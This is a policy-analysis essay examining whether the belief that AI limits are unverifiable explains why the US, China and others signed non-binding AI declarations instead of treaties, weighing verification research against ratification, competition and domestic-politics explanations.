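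If the meeting went that way, the delegations probably never reached the question of how to verify a limit. But the witnesses the newspaper names are American, and one of them doubts that China was as uninterested as it claimed. That witness, Daniel Remler, led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks.

A government may see a limit on AI as a trap because it expects to be kept in second place even if everybody complies, and verification would not address that fear. China's complaints about export controls suggest this fear, though they don't rule out worries about cheating.

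Some Americans doubted that they could detect a secret Chinese programme. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the Los Angeles Times in 2026 that people in the American AI community suspect China's stated focus on practical applications may be cover for a project "hidden in the mountains somewhere" to build artificial general intelligence. The term means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Sheehan was not describing the officials who had negotiated in 2023 and 2024, however, and by 2026 the difficulty of verification had become conventional wisdom. The Los Angeles Times wrote, without attributing the view to anyone, that military AI was the area "where trust is lowest and verification would be hardest".

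Sullivan's later remarks are fair evidence of what he believed in office, because algorithms were already just as hard to count then, but the remarks do little to show that this belief guided the negotiations.

### Three meanings of "unverifiable"

An official who calls a limit unverifiable may mean any of these things:

- Nobody could ever verify it, because no evidence, however complete, would settle whether a country had complied.
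- Nobody can verify it yet, because the methods for collecting or interpreting the evidence don't exist.
- Nobody could verify it without access that governments would refuse.

Each problem has a different remedy. If nobody could ever verify a limit, the government should reword it. If the tools to verify it don't exist yet, the government can fund research. If the obstacle is access, research can help only by reducing what inspectors need to see, and governments have to negotiate any access that inspectors still need.

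A ban on a military use, such as drones that select their own targets, is verifiable in principle if the treaty defines "select", because a drone either has software that does this or it doesn't. (The Lima statement doesn't meet this condition, because it leaves "human control" undefined.) The tools for verification are weak, because the software is invisible from outside and its owner can change it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that few practical methods had been proposed and suggested several of its own. Inspectors could examine only the subsystems that control the use of force and check whether they contain AI chips. They could then leave behind a device that measures the faint radiation the computer gives off, since a change in the pattern might mean that somebody had changed the code. CSET acknowledges that these ideas need more research. Even if they work,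 a government would have to let a rival inspect some of its most closely guarded equipment.

Limits on capabilities are harder to verify. Suppose two governments agree that no model may exceed a certain level of skill at hacking. A test can show that a model exceeds that level, but a model that scores below it may still have the skill, because the testers may not have found the right way to ask. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) points out that developers update models after release and users discover new abilities in them. It describes tests in both the United States and China as immature and largely unstandardised. A limit on everything a model might be able to do comes close to being unverifiable in principle.

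Governments could avoid much of that by writing the limit as a score on a named test. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a rule that training must stop if a model's offensive cyber ability reaches a set level on an objective benchmark. Inspectors would then need the tools and access to confirm that they had tested the right model and that the result was genuine. However, a model could stay below the permitted score and still be dangerous in ways the test missed.

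A compute threshold has no comparable problem in principle. The amount of computation in a training run can be expressed as a number, and a very large run needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors can count the chips, but existing tools are inadequate for establishing what the chips have been doing. Access is also a problem, because the same data centre may serve commercial customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. Daley notes that a monitor could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

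### What experts thought before Bletchley

In 2023, government advisers could have read a careful treatment of these problems in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, which Megan Lamberth and Paul Scharre published in October 2022 through the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They published a shorter version, *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2023, six months before Bletchley. Both dealt with military AI. Lamberth and Scharre considered a ban on all military AI unworkable but thought limits on some applications might be feasible.

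Their starting point is that a "smart" weapon can look exactly like a "dumb" one. They consider four ways around this:

1. States could admit inspectors to examine the software. Lamberth and Scharre consider this weak, because the owner could replace the software after the inspectors left. Continuous monitoring might catch the change, but a routine update on the eve of a conflict could then set off a false alarm at the worst moment.
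2. States could limit something visible instead. If they feared swarms of small intelligent drones, they could ban all small armed drones, intelligent or not. Several Cold War treaties banned whole classes of missile for this reason, since nobody could easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads.
3. States could regulate how a system behaves where others can see it, for example how an uncrewed warship acts near other ships.
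4. States could restrict the computing hardware that advanced models need.

Lamberth and Scharre, two well-known specialists, cite AI in nuclear command and control as a case where regulating behaviour does not help, because restrictions there "would likely not be observable by an adversary". They published this more than a year before Biden and Xi made a promise of this kind in Lima. But they did not say such promises were a bad idea. They point to several agreements that have worked without formal verification, including the 1899 ban on expanding bullets, and argue that what matters is whether states can see enough of each other's compliance by some means.

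They were more hopeful about hardware. The computation used to train the largest models had grown about ten billionfold between 2010 and 2022, which left only a few rich companies able to train them. But they saw hardware controls mainly as a way to keep advanced AI from others, and they listed the weaknesses of such controls. A trained model needs much less computing power to run than it took to train, and it can leak, as Meta's LLaMA model did. Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for training. The amount needed to reach a given level of accuracy on a standard image-recognition test halved every nine months from 2012 to 2021.

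The American government was already acting on a similar view. In October 2022 it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, including chips made in other countries. A government doesn't normally base a policy on tracking chips if it thinks nobody can track them, so this is indirect evidence that it thought tracking was possible. The evidence is limited, though, because verifying a threshold is harder than restricting exports. Export restrictions can work even if some chips get through, since training a leading model takes a great many. Verifying a threshold requires accounting for the chips a country already has and what it does with them.

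Baker, then at Stanford University, studied three families of nuclear agreements: those that stop countries acquiring weapons, those that limited the American and Soviet or Russian arsenals, and the test bans. The strongest widely used verification system in each family had no known major failure. Earlier systems did worse. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to sites that international inspectors were visiting. Its near success persuaded governments to give the inspectors more power.

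Baker then considered whether each objection that governments had raised in nuclear negotiations would be more serious for AI. He covered only training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips, with verification built into the chips, for instance as a log that shows whether anyone has tampered with it.

- On secrecy, he notes that a country might have to disclose where its data centres are, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.
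- On cost, his rough calculations put the direct costs of inspection at or below those that countries accept to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.
- On the lack of precedents, he observes that every strong nuclear system grew out of a weaker one. International inspectors began with research reactors and only later covered all of a country's nuclear facilities.

Baker concluded that governments could reduce the foreseeable problems to a level that earlier governments had managed, but that this would take two preparations, which he called "tall orders". Somebody had to develop secure and affordable ways of checking chips without exposing what ran on them, and governments had to set up a limited verification system early, with enough authority to expand it later.

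Baker calls a difficulty "manageable" if some nuclear agreement coped with a similar one, and he judges the difficulties one at a time, though an AI treaty would face all of them together. Nor had anyone made the preparations in 2023. An official who agreed with Baker's study could therefore still have told a minister that a compute threshold was unverifiable with the tools of the day, but could not fairly have said that it would stay that way. Baker also warned that governments would probably accept less intrusive verification for AI than for nuclear weapons because they gave AI a lower priority. Better chips would not remove that doubt, because it concerns how much governments wanted an agreement.

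### Proposals since 2024

Two detailed surveys have appeared since then. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is dated November 2024, the month of the Lima statement, which was too late to influence any of the texts signed by then. Scher and Thiergart both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has called for a halt to frontier development, so they had reason to hope that verification would work.

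Their main finding is that giving inspectors access can often replace technology. International inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none were removed. A less intrusive method would establish each chip's location from how quickly it responds to signals from servers around the world, but this would require chips that are much harder to tamper with.

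Inspectors who know where the chips are still can't tell whether they are training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart describe a way to check, in which a data centre keeps a record of what its chips have done and inspectors re-run some of the declared work. If the verified work accounts for nearly all the available chip time, too little is left for a violation. But the work has to be re-run on computers that both governments trust not to leak secrets, and rival governments have no such facility.

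Scher and Thiergart also suggest a method that doesn't require looking at the code. Chips that train a model together have to exchange far more data than chips that only answer users' questions send out. Inspectors could therefore restrict the connections between groups of chips so that each group could serve customers but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only small changes to existing technology and physical access.

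They believe governments could probably verify many agreements "even if it is needed very soon", given enough political will and some cooperation from the countries concerned. But they say the vast majority of the methods they describe need years of research first. They estimate one device, a secure processor attached to existing chips, could be designed and tested in under two years. Their greatest worries about a compute threshold are that developers might spread a training run over many smaller sites and that better algorithms will get more out of the same computation.

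Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, examined in more detail how the methods would fit together. Most of the team worked at RAND, an American research organisation, and they drew on 18 interviews with experts. They say inspectors must confirm both that large groups of chips are being used as their owner declares and that there are no undeclared uses. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle work on its own, so that a failure in one wouldn't ruin the whole system.

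| Layer | How it would work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Features built into AI chips | The chip records its own activity for confidential analysis | Chipmakers must adopt far more secure designs, and owners may have to replace existing chips |
| Taps on the network | A device that both sides have vetted compares data passing between chips with the declared work | Nobody has shown how to analyse the data reliably |
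| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors compare the readings with the declared work and re-run part of it | Both sides need computers they trust, and tests for falsified code and data |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers expose a violation | Some people lie well |
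| National intelligence | Each state uses spies, intercepts and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the evidence |

Baker and colleagues expect that states "could eventually verify compliance". They found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified, but this does not show that the answers would withstand attack by a hostile intelligence service. They say a determined state could probably get around the chip-based and sensor-based layers until researchers make substantial progress. Their paper had not been formally peer reviewed. Mauricio Baker also wrote the 2023 study, and Scher and Thiergart relied on his unpublished work, so the three reports are not independent.

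The verification layers that need little preparation are those that depend on people, and they would expose violations more readily in an open country than in a closed one. Baker and colleagues discuss ways to protect whistleblowers from their own governments, but an American official could reasonably doubt that these protections would work. Until the technical layers are ready, the more open country would give up more privacy than it gained in assurance.

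### How better monitoring can make agreement harder

It seems natural to expect that limits will become easier to agree on as these tools improve. Daley argued in August 2026 that the opposite can happen. He considers an agreement under which the United States and China must declare any training run above a set amount of computation and let the other side monitor it. His argument is about how the parts of the problem affect each other:

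1. The inspected government worries about what its rival could infer from the monitoring data, so it provides less.
2. With less data, the rival is less sure that it is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement at home use that doubt to demand a stricter standard of proof.
4. A stricter standard calls for more intrusive monitoring, and this increases the original worry.

AI makes the problem worse because software that can spot a forbidden training run can also extract other secrets from the same records. A series of harmless-looking reports might reveal the timing of a laboratory's experiments or how often a country's computers break down. A rival can also keep the data and analyse it again years later with better software, so a government has to consider what future systems might find in it.

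Daley's argument applies to data that a government has to hand over, and most proposals for monitoring AI depend on such data. It does not apply to satellites, which each side could use without the other's permission. Satellites made SALT I possible even though they also revealed a great deal about each side's forces.

He proposes designing monitoring to reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, with a record that lets the inspected country see what was collected. He calls this filterability, and he concedes that nobody knows whether it would work against a hostile state. He also wants experts from both sides to test monitoring systems together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists did this for nuclear test monitoring, though it took two decades.

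Daley gives no example of the full cycle, so it is best treated as a hypothesis. His point about standards of proof has better historical support. During the debates over a complete nuclear test ban, opponents pointed out that an underground explosion could be muffled. The method was real but difficult, and opponents and supporters made different assumptions about how difficult. An official who calls a limit on AI unverifiable may likewise be reporting a technical finding, or may have set a standard of proof that no agreement could meet.

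### Sceptics of AI arms control

Some critics think that verification between the United States and China would fail regardless of the technology. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China would sign an agreement and then break it. They say American courts and institutions would make the United States comply, while the Chinese Communist Party would prevent enforcement in China. Since China is behind, it would gain by slowing the United States down. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of Cold War agreements as precedents.

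Dodge and Hochberg also doubt that inspectors would have anything useful to look at, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon "with no inspectable change in inventory". They disclose that an AI model largely wrote the middle part of their article, which contains this passage, from ideas developed in conversation with one of them.

One reply is that an expectation of cheating is a reason to insist on verification, and a reason to refuse any agreement only if cheating would go undetected or unpunished. The point about the legal brief and the email is sound for a limit on uses, but it has little force against a compute threshold, which restricts how a model is trained and not what somebody later asks it to do. Dodge and Hochberg say that computing time cannot be inspected or capped either, yet they want the United States to control chips, cloud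 access and even chips already sold, which requires much of the same tracking. They admit that current controls leak, and they mention three men whom Singapore charged with fraud over servers said to contain restricted Nvidia chips. They could answer that an embargo still slows China down even if it leaks, whereas a treaty that China evades would restrict only the United States.

The sceptics have a better case on punishment. The other powers knew that Germany was violating the Versailles Treaty and did nothing. But perfect monitoring would not have prevented this failure of enforcement. If American officials avoided limits on AI because they expected violations to go unpunished, then unverifiability was not the cause.

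The sceptics' account of Chinese motives also fits poorly with what happened in Geneva. A government that hoped to sign limits and ignore them should have welcomed American proposals, but Sullivan remembers Chinese officials treating them as traps. China may prefer limits of its own design, as Dodge and Hochberg suggest when they describe its plan for a World AI Cooperation Organization. Each government may also suspect the other of planning to sign limits and ignore them.

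In May 2026, before anyone had proposed sending inspectors, Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he was wary of even holding talks with Beijing about AI. He doubted that China was "a trustworthy partner" and thought the contact would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, raise a more technical doubt in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. They want AI arms control to succeed but explain why it isn't ready. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, inspectors measured the neutrons coming from warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. According to Fujimoto and Benz, nobody has a comparable measurement that would show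 in advance whether an AI system will do harm. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside AI models, but their methods do not yet give results that all experts would accept.

Nuclear inspectors counted missiles and never had to predict what a missile would do. An AI agreement could also limit things that inspectors can count, as Lamberth and Scharre proposed for small drones. But a government would learn less than it wants to know from a count of drones, because two physically identical drones may behave very differently if one runs better software, while two missiles of the same type are about equally dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time for AI arms control "may not be now", because governments are still working out what they want from military AI, and they recommend confidence-building measures in the meantime.

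### The belief and its basis for each kind of limit

By 2022, specialists had written that bans on military uses of AI could not be verified, and officials who followed the subject probably agreed. This belief was largely justified where the use is hidden in software, as in nuclear command and control, because inspectors lack the tools to confirm such a ban and are unlikely to get the access they would need. It was less justified for weapons that other countries can see, because governments could have limited a visible feature instead of the software.

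Sullivan's remarks suggest that at least one senior American official believed limits on AI capabilities could not be verified, though he expressed this view later. The emphasis at Bletchley on how little anyone could yet measure also suggests that this belief was present. It was justified in 2023 for any limit on models' general capabilities, and it still is. Governments could instead have set a limit on models' scores on a particular test, but the tests were too immature to show that a model below the limit was safe.

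The evidence that limits were seen as unverifiable is weakest for compute thresholds. Experts who wrote about these thresholds before the Bletchley summit thought them the most promising kind of limit, and the US government was already trying to control where the chips went. Nobody could yet confirm how a rival's chips were being used, but an official would have been wrong to conclude that nobody ever could. Officials also had no technical reason to reject a simpler agreement to declare large data centres and let inspectors count the chips.

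## Reasons for declarations other than verification

Even if officials in 2023 believed that nobody could check a limit on AI, that belief may have had little effect on what they signed. The fourth premise of the verification explanation, that the belief decided the form of the commitments, would then be false. Governments avoid treaties for many reasons. One way to test each reason is to imagine that cheap, reliable inspection had been available. If governments would still have published a declaration, the reason competes with the verification explanation. If inspection would have removed or reduced the obstacle to a treaty, the reason complements the verification explanation.

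### Four motives for informality

Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that a treaty makes a promise more believable because a government publicly stakes its country's reputation on it. Charles Lipson, a political scientist, counts everything from an oral deal to a detailed executive agreement as informal. He thinks states choose such agreements in order to:

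1. avoid a formal and visible national pledge;
2. avoid the political obstacles to ratification;
3. reach agreement quickly and quietly;
4. remain free to change the deal later, or even to renounce it.

Lipson doesn't list verification among the reasons for making deals informal. He also doesn't think informal deals are about less important things, since one of them ended the Cuban missile crisis.

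The SALT II commitments changed form while the means of checking them stayed much the same. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty, which limited long-range missiles and bombers, in 1979, but the Senate never voted on it. In March 1981 Ronald Reagan's State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty if Moscow showed the same restraint. Reagan kept attacking the treaty, telling reporters in May 1982 that it "simply legitimizes an arms race", but he confirmed the policy at the end of that month. For several years an informal promise took the place of a ratified treaty, mainly because of American politics. Verification played some part too, because opponents had doubted that the United States could monitor Soviet missile tests after it lost its listening posts in Iran.

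Lipson's first motive fits AI poorly. Governments held the Bletchley summit in front of the world's press, and Sullivan made a point of telling reporters that the Lima sentence was an agreement. These governments wanted people to notice their promises but did not want to be held to anything precise.

Speed is a more convincing reason. Rishi Sunak announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 and held it less than five months later, whereas governments spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, warn that AI laboratories can change global security faster than states and international organisations can design rules. *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), from the British research programme K4DD, attributes the popularity of non-binding AI agreements to how quickly governments can adopt and adapt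 them. But speed can't explain why no treaty followed in the three years after the summit.

There is also some evidence that states choose declarations to keep their options open. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, told the military trade publication Breaking Defense that the American declaration on military AI was useful because "it's not binding and so I think it gives us some wiggle room".

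Scholars of soft law also describe a *sovereignty cost*. A government that accepts a precise obligation, and lets an outside body interpret it, gives up some control over its own affairs. When a technology is new, the government can't tell in advance how much control it would give up, so it may prefer a looser text while it learns more. This matches what Sunak said about not yet understanding AI well enough to write sensible laws. But governments can also manage uncertainty within a treaty. In 1985 they signed a binding convention on the ozone layer that required little beyond research and cooperation, and two years later they agreed on cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals in the Montreal Protocol. They could have begun with a similar convention on AI. Uncertainty therefore better explains why the AI commitments are so modest than why they aren't legally binding.

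### The two-thirds rule in the Senate

For the United States, ratification is the most concrete of Lipson's obstacles. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, so 34 senators can block one if all 100 vote. Presidents often have to make concessions to win those votes. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) finds that the concession is usually extra defence effort in areas the treaty doesn't cover. Presidents with a reputation as doves have to concede more because senators are less willing to take their word that an arms reduction is safe. While seeking ratification of New START in 2010, the Obama administration promised about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, with six more votes in favour than it needed.

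An executive agreement avoids the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Congress can approve one by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did in 1972 for the SALT I limits on offensive missiles. A president can also make some agreements alone, but a 1961 law bars the government from accepting militarily significant limits on American forces or weapons without a treaty or an act of Congress. Breaking Defense wrote in November 2023 that American law "arguably" kept Biden from accepting a binding restriction on AI by himself. Biden would probably also have needed Congress to enforce a cap on AI training by private companies, although such a cap is not clearly a limit on weapons.

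Biden had 65 days left in office when he met Xi in Lima, and his party held 51 Senate seats. The Senate had taken more than eight months to approve New START after Obama signed it, so a new treaty was not feasible. A readout did not need the Senate's consent, but Donald Trump could drop the commitment without giving notice.

This explains Lima well, as it does the lack of any deep limit that included the United States. It works less well for modest promises. The 1972 agreement on avoiding incidents at sea and the 1988 agreement on giving notice of missile launches both bound the United States without a Senate vote, and a president could probably have accepted a duty to notify other governments of large training runs in the same way. The Senate has also approved a treaty it couldn't verify, the Moscow Treaty, by 95 votes to none in 2003. President George W. Bush had been willing to do without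 a formal treaty, but Vladimir Putin wanted one. There is no public evidence that Xi asked Biden for a treaty on AI.

The Senate's two-thirds rule for treaties also applies only to the United States. China's government has no independent legislature to persuade, and Britain and its European partners could have made a treaty among themselves, though it would have left out most of the leading AI developers.

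Ratification and verification are hard to separate because senators ask how a president will catch cheating. Kennedy answered that question in advance in his message on the 1963 test ban. To win approval for an AI limit that nobody could check, a president would presumably have had to offer senators more concessions, or would have failed. Reliable inspection would have made approval easier, though it wouldn't have given Biden more time.

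### Leaders who can't see how far ahead they are

Most arms control deals with weapons that somebody already has. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, a paper he last revised in May 2026, asks why states so rarely agree on limits before anyone has built the weapon. Justin Canfil, a political scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, blames secrecy:

1. States keep a new technology secret so that others can't copy it.
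2. The same secrecy makes it hard for the leading state to judge how quickly others are catching up.
3. While its lead looks safe, the leading state has little reason to accept a limit.
4. By the time it discovers a close follower, the technology is usually emerging or already in use, and the leader is caught in a competition that it can't win.

A leader has a reason to accept limits early only if it is unusually far-sighted and suspects that its advantage will be brief. Canfil tests this with a mathematical model, original data on anticipatory agreements since 1850, and the little-known cases of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems.

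American interest in controlling the weather for military purposes peaked in the early 1970s. According to *Can they control the weather?* (Canfil, 2024), the United States gave up the research because it feared opening a "Pandora's box" and letting the technology fall into the wrong hands, not because the idea was impossible. A 1977 treaty then banned hostile changes to the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, and about 78 countries have joined it, according to PreventionWeb's republication of the article. The treaty is legally binding and lets a party complain to the UN Security Council, but it doesn't provide for routine inspections.

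Canfil presented an earlier version of his argument at the Belfer Center's *Controlling Tomorrow* seminar. He said that anticipatory bans are far more common than even supporters of arms control had suggested, and that governments sometimes agree to them without trust or verifiability. That version relied on a different mechanism, in which leaders don't yet know what a technology can do and hear conflicting advice from factions inside their own government. In both versions, the most important factor is whether leaders think the weapon will be worth having.

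Canfil's explanation is easy to confuse with the verification explanation because secrecy is central to both. In the verification explanation, a government wants a limit but fears that its rival will cheat after signing, a problem that inspections after an agreement would solve. In Canfil's, the leading government doesn't yet want a limit because it can't see how close its rival is, so it needs better intelligence before negotiations begin.

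Canfil suggests that his findings may help explain the race for artificial superintelligence. Many people in Washington assumed a comfortable American lead until January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones. Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry and urged companies to compete harder. Canfil would expect this response if the discovery came too late, but a government that simply wanted to win would be just as likely to respond this way. His mechanism is probably weaker for AI than for secret weapons, since anyone can test released models. It applies better to models that companies and governments keep to themselves.

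### Staying ahead and keeping rules light

American and Chinese officials have said openly that they want their countries to lead. In September 2022, a little over a year before Bletchley, Sullivan said of advanced chips and other foundational technologies that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Biden's national security memorandum on AI, signed three weeks before he met Xi in Lima, made American leadership in developing safe AI its first objective. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

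Dodge and Hochberg are surely right that states invest heavily in AI because it could greatly increase their power. Lamberth and Scharre (CNAS, 2022) cite the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof's finding that countries tend to resist banning weapons that have proved useful. They also note that powerful states have sometimes tried to restrict weapons that threatened their position. A government that is ahead in AI has little need for that kind of protection unless it fears losing its lead.

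Better inspection wouldn't overcome the wish to lead and might make a limit less attractive. A state that expects to win a race loses more from a cap that everyone obeys than from one it can quietly evade. A state in second place fears being kept there, as Chinese officials at Geneva apparently did. This motive therefore competes directly with the verification explanation. However, a leader that would gladly stop if its rival did too needs verification most, because it fears the rival will overtake it in secret.

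Governments' spending suggests that they thought a lead in AI was valuable, and the form of the declarations depends on that belief, whether or not it was correct. Lawfare, however, published an argument that AI capabilities will spread so quickly that a temporary lead brings "only minimal rewards", and that a lasting victory would require a state to disable its competitor for good.

The military AI declaration is the clearest sign that Washington preferred a declaration for reasons other than verification. According to Breaking Defense, the American approach was meant to fend off calls for a binding ban on "killer robots" and to leave the United States and its allies room to explore responsible uses. The magazine also saw no sign that Washington or Beijing would accept a binding restriction on its freedom of action in AI. These are a journalist's judgements, not official admissions. If they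 are right, Washington used the declaration to avoid a treaty it did not want, and unverifiability does not explain the choice.

Governments also wanted AI companies to grow. Sunak said in his speech before Bletchley that Britain would "not rush to regulate", and called this a point of principle because the country believed in innovation. The Bletchley Declaration recommends that countries consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. About two weeks after the summit, France, Germany and Italy jointly proposed that makers of the most general AI models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct, instead of stricter rules in the European Union's planned AI law. They proposed this even though they had no need to worry about hidden data centres in one another's countries. France and Germany both had young AI companies that they hoped would catch up with American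 ones.

AI companies disagreed about regulation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the US Senate in May 2023 to consider licensing the most powerful models, which might also have made it harder for smaller companies to compete. Commercial interest explains why governments put no duties on companies, but not why governments didn't bind themselves to share the results of their own safety tests, which they could have done at little or no commercial cost.

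### Disagreement over what to limit and whom to include

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for a decade under rules that let any participant block a decision. China says it supports a ban, but it defines an autonomous weapon as one that has no human oversight at all and can't be switched off once it is running, so its ban would leave out nearly everything an army might want to build. Inspectors can't settle a dispute like this because the parties haven't agreed on what inspectors should look for.

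The dispute over frontier AI goes further, because China and the United States want to restrain different things. In October 2023, about two weeks before the Bletchley summit, Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply chain. This was obviously aimed at American export controls. The United States wanted to discuss dangerous models and had no intention of bargaining away the controls.

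Vague language lets governments sign despite such differences. Lipson gives the example of the Basic Principles Agreement, which Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in May 1972, within days of the SALT I accords. It was so ambiguous that the United States wrongly seemed to accept the Soviet view of competition in other parts of the world. The two governments had just accepted binding limits on missiles, which each could monitor by satellite. They added the declaration for matters on which they disagreed, so a declaration between rivals isn't always a substitute for a limit they can't verify.

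Seeking broad support can also weaken a declaration. In November 2023 Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, explained why the American declaration on military AI had lost its most specific promise, a clause on human control of nuclear weapons. She said many governments had welcomed the clause, but consultations had shown that the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion", so the Americans removed it to keep it from becoming "a stumbling block for States to endorse". She didn't mention verification. By mid-November, Breaking Defense counted 45 other countries that had endorsed the declaration. China, the United States' main rival, was not among them. Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said that Beijing was still concentrating on countering American efforts to set the rules and regarded "responsible" as a politically charged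 word.

K4DD argues that non-binding agreements attract more participants because they have no built-in penalty for breaking them. Its most striking example is UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which applies to all of the UN cultural organisation's members, currently 194. Governments were therefore already using non-binding texts for AI two years before Bletchley, on subjects such as human rights and inclusiveness, where nobody was proposing inspections. Diplomats preparing the later summits may have followed this habit without asking whether a treaty was possible.

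The wish to include China doesn't account for everything, however, since the Seoul texts were no firmer without it.

### Unpredictable politics and light monitoring

The reasons so far concern whether governments want a binding limit. Vaynman (2026), in *Enemies in Agreement*, asks why some rivals who reach an agreement accept inspectors while others settle for exchanging reports. Jane Vaynman, who also co-wrote the arms control model described earlier, thinks that domestic politics is an important part of the answer. A change of leader or a wave of unrest makes other governments less sure that a state's old attitude to cooperation will last. She argues that this uncertainty can lead to agreement in two ways:

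- *Hedging* happens between states that expect each other to show restraint. They normally need nothing in writing. When one becomes less predictable, they write an agreement with light monitoring, such as regular reports, for reassurance.
- *Risking* happens between states that expect each other to cheat. They normally sign nothing. When one becomes less predictable, there is a real chance that it would keep a deal, so an agreement becomes worth trying, but only with intensive monitoring.

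Suppose a deal with a rival is worth 10 if the rival is honest and nothing if it cheats, because inspectors would expose the cheating before it did any harm. The inspections cost 3 either way. If the chance of honesty is 10%, the deal's expected value is 1 − 3 = −2, and nobody signs. If the chance is 50%, the expected value is 5 − 3 = 2, and the deal is worth signing. Now suppose that, between friendlier states, undetected cheating would cause a loss of 6, and a reporting system that costs 1 would reveal it in time. If the chance of cheating is 10%, the expected loss without reports is 0.6, which is less than the reports cost, so they aren't worth having. If the chance is 50%, the expected loss is 3, and the reports are worth having.

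Vaynman believes that each side's doubts about the other's leaders probably helped make the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty possible. In September 1987, Reagan's advisers argued over how much verification to demand and whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate. Gorbachev's advisers had been studying how much a scandal and a lost midterm election had weakened Reagan. Vaynman also draws on a catalogue of about 225 arms control agreements since 1713.

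She accepts that inspections cost money and reveal weaknesses. But how much monitoring states want depends on how much they fear cheating, which can change with an election or a new party leader. An inspection method may therefore be worth using one year and not the next, even if the technology stays the same. Officials who call a limit unverifiable are partly making a judgement about the other country's politics.

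Washington and Beijing seem to expect cheating on any serious limit on AI, so Vaynman's theory predicts either no agreement or an intrusive one. So far there has been none. The Lima statement looks more like hedging. Neither government wanted a machine to start a nuclear war, and they put that in writing eleven days after an American election that would change the administration. But hedging should produce at least some exchange of information, and the Lima statement provided for none. The bargaining had also begun about a year before the election. Vaynman's theory can't explain why the statement wasn't a treaty, because she counts any agreement with written rules as formal, whether or not it has legal force.

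### How the motives combine

For a limit on AI to be adopted, at least two governments had to want it, agree on what it covered, find a way to check it that both would accept, and win approval at home. If talks fail over what to limit, as the Geneva talks apparently did, nobody finds out whether the governments could have agreed on inspections. Unverifiability might well have blocked a proposal later, but that wouldn't explain why no proposal got that far.

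| Reason | What it explains best | Would good inspection have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | The Lima readout; no deep limit with the United States | Partly, by reassuring senators |
| Speed and uncertainty | The form of the first summit texts | Hardly |
| Hidden relative progress | Leaders' late interest in limits | Only if they could see rivals' progress before negotiating |
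| Wish to keep a lead | No deep limits | No, unless the leader would stop if its rival did |
| Commercial interest | No duties on companies | No |
| Disagreement and wide membership | Vague wording; the missing nuclear clause | No |
| Unpredictable politics | How much monitoring rivals demand | Yes, if it made the risk worth taking |

Several of these reasons could each have been enough to produce a declaration instead of a treaty. In Lima, Biden had too little time left in office to conclude a treaty, even with perfect inspection. In such cases, solving the verification problem would have changed nothing, and it is misleading to say that the declaration resulted "largely" from unverifiability. The verification explanation is stronger where the reasons reinforce each other, for instance where fear of undetected cheating would have turned senators against a limit that a president wanted.

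Officials' own explanations are limited evidence of why they chose declarations. A government that doesn't want a limit has good reason to cite verification problems, because doing so sounds responsible and shifts blame to the other side, as Washington sometimes did with its Cold War inspection proposals. Officials also have reason to understate concerns about verification, since a government hosting China at a summit is unlikely to say publicly that it expects China to cheat.

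Suppose that 80% of governments that truly want a limit would cite verification as the obstacle, and that 60% of those that don't want one would say the same. An observer who began with no idea which kind of government was speaking, and so put the odds at even, should then raise the probability that it wants a limit only from 50% to about 57%. (These numbers are invented too.)

Actions that an insincere government would avoid are better evidence of sincerity. In 1986, while Moscow was calling for a complete nuclear test ban, it let American scientists set up seismometers near its main test site in Kazakhstan. A government that meant to keep testing in secret would have been much less likely to do that. If Washington or Beijing offered to let the other's experts try out monitoring equipment at one of its own large data centres, the offer would be good evidence that the government making it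 wanted a limit and that verification was the obstacle.

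## Cases that tell the explanations apart

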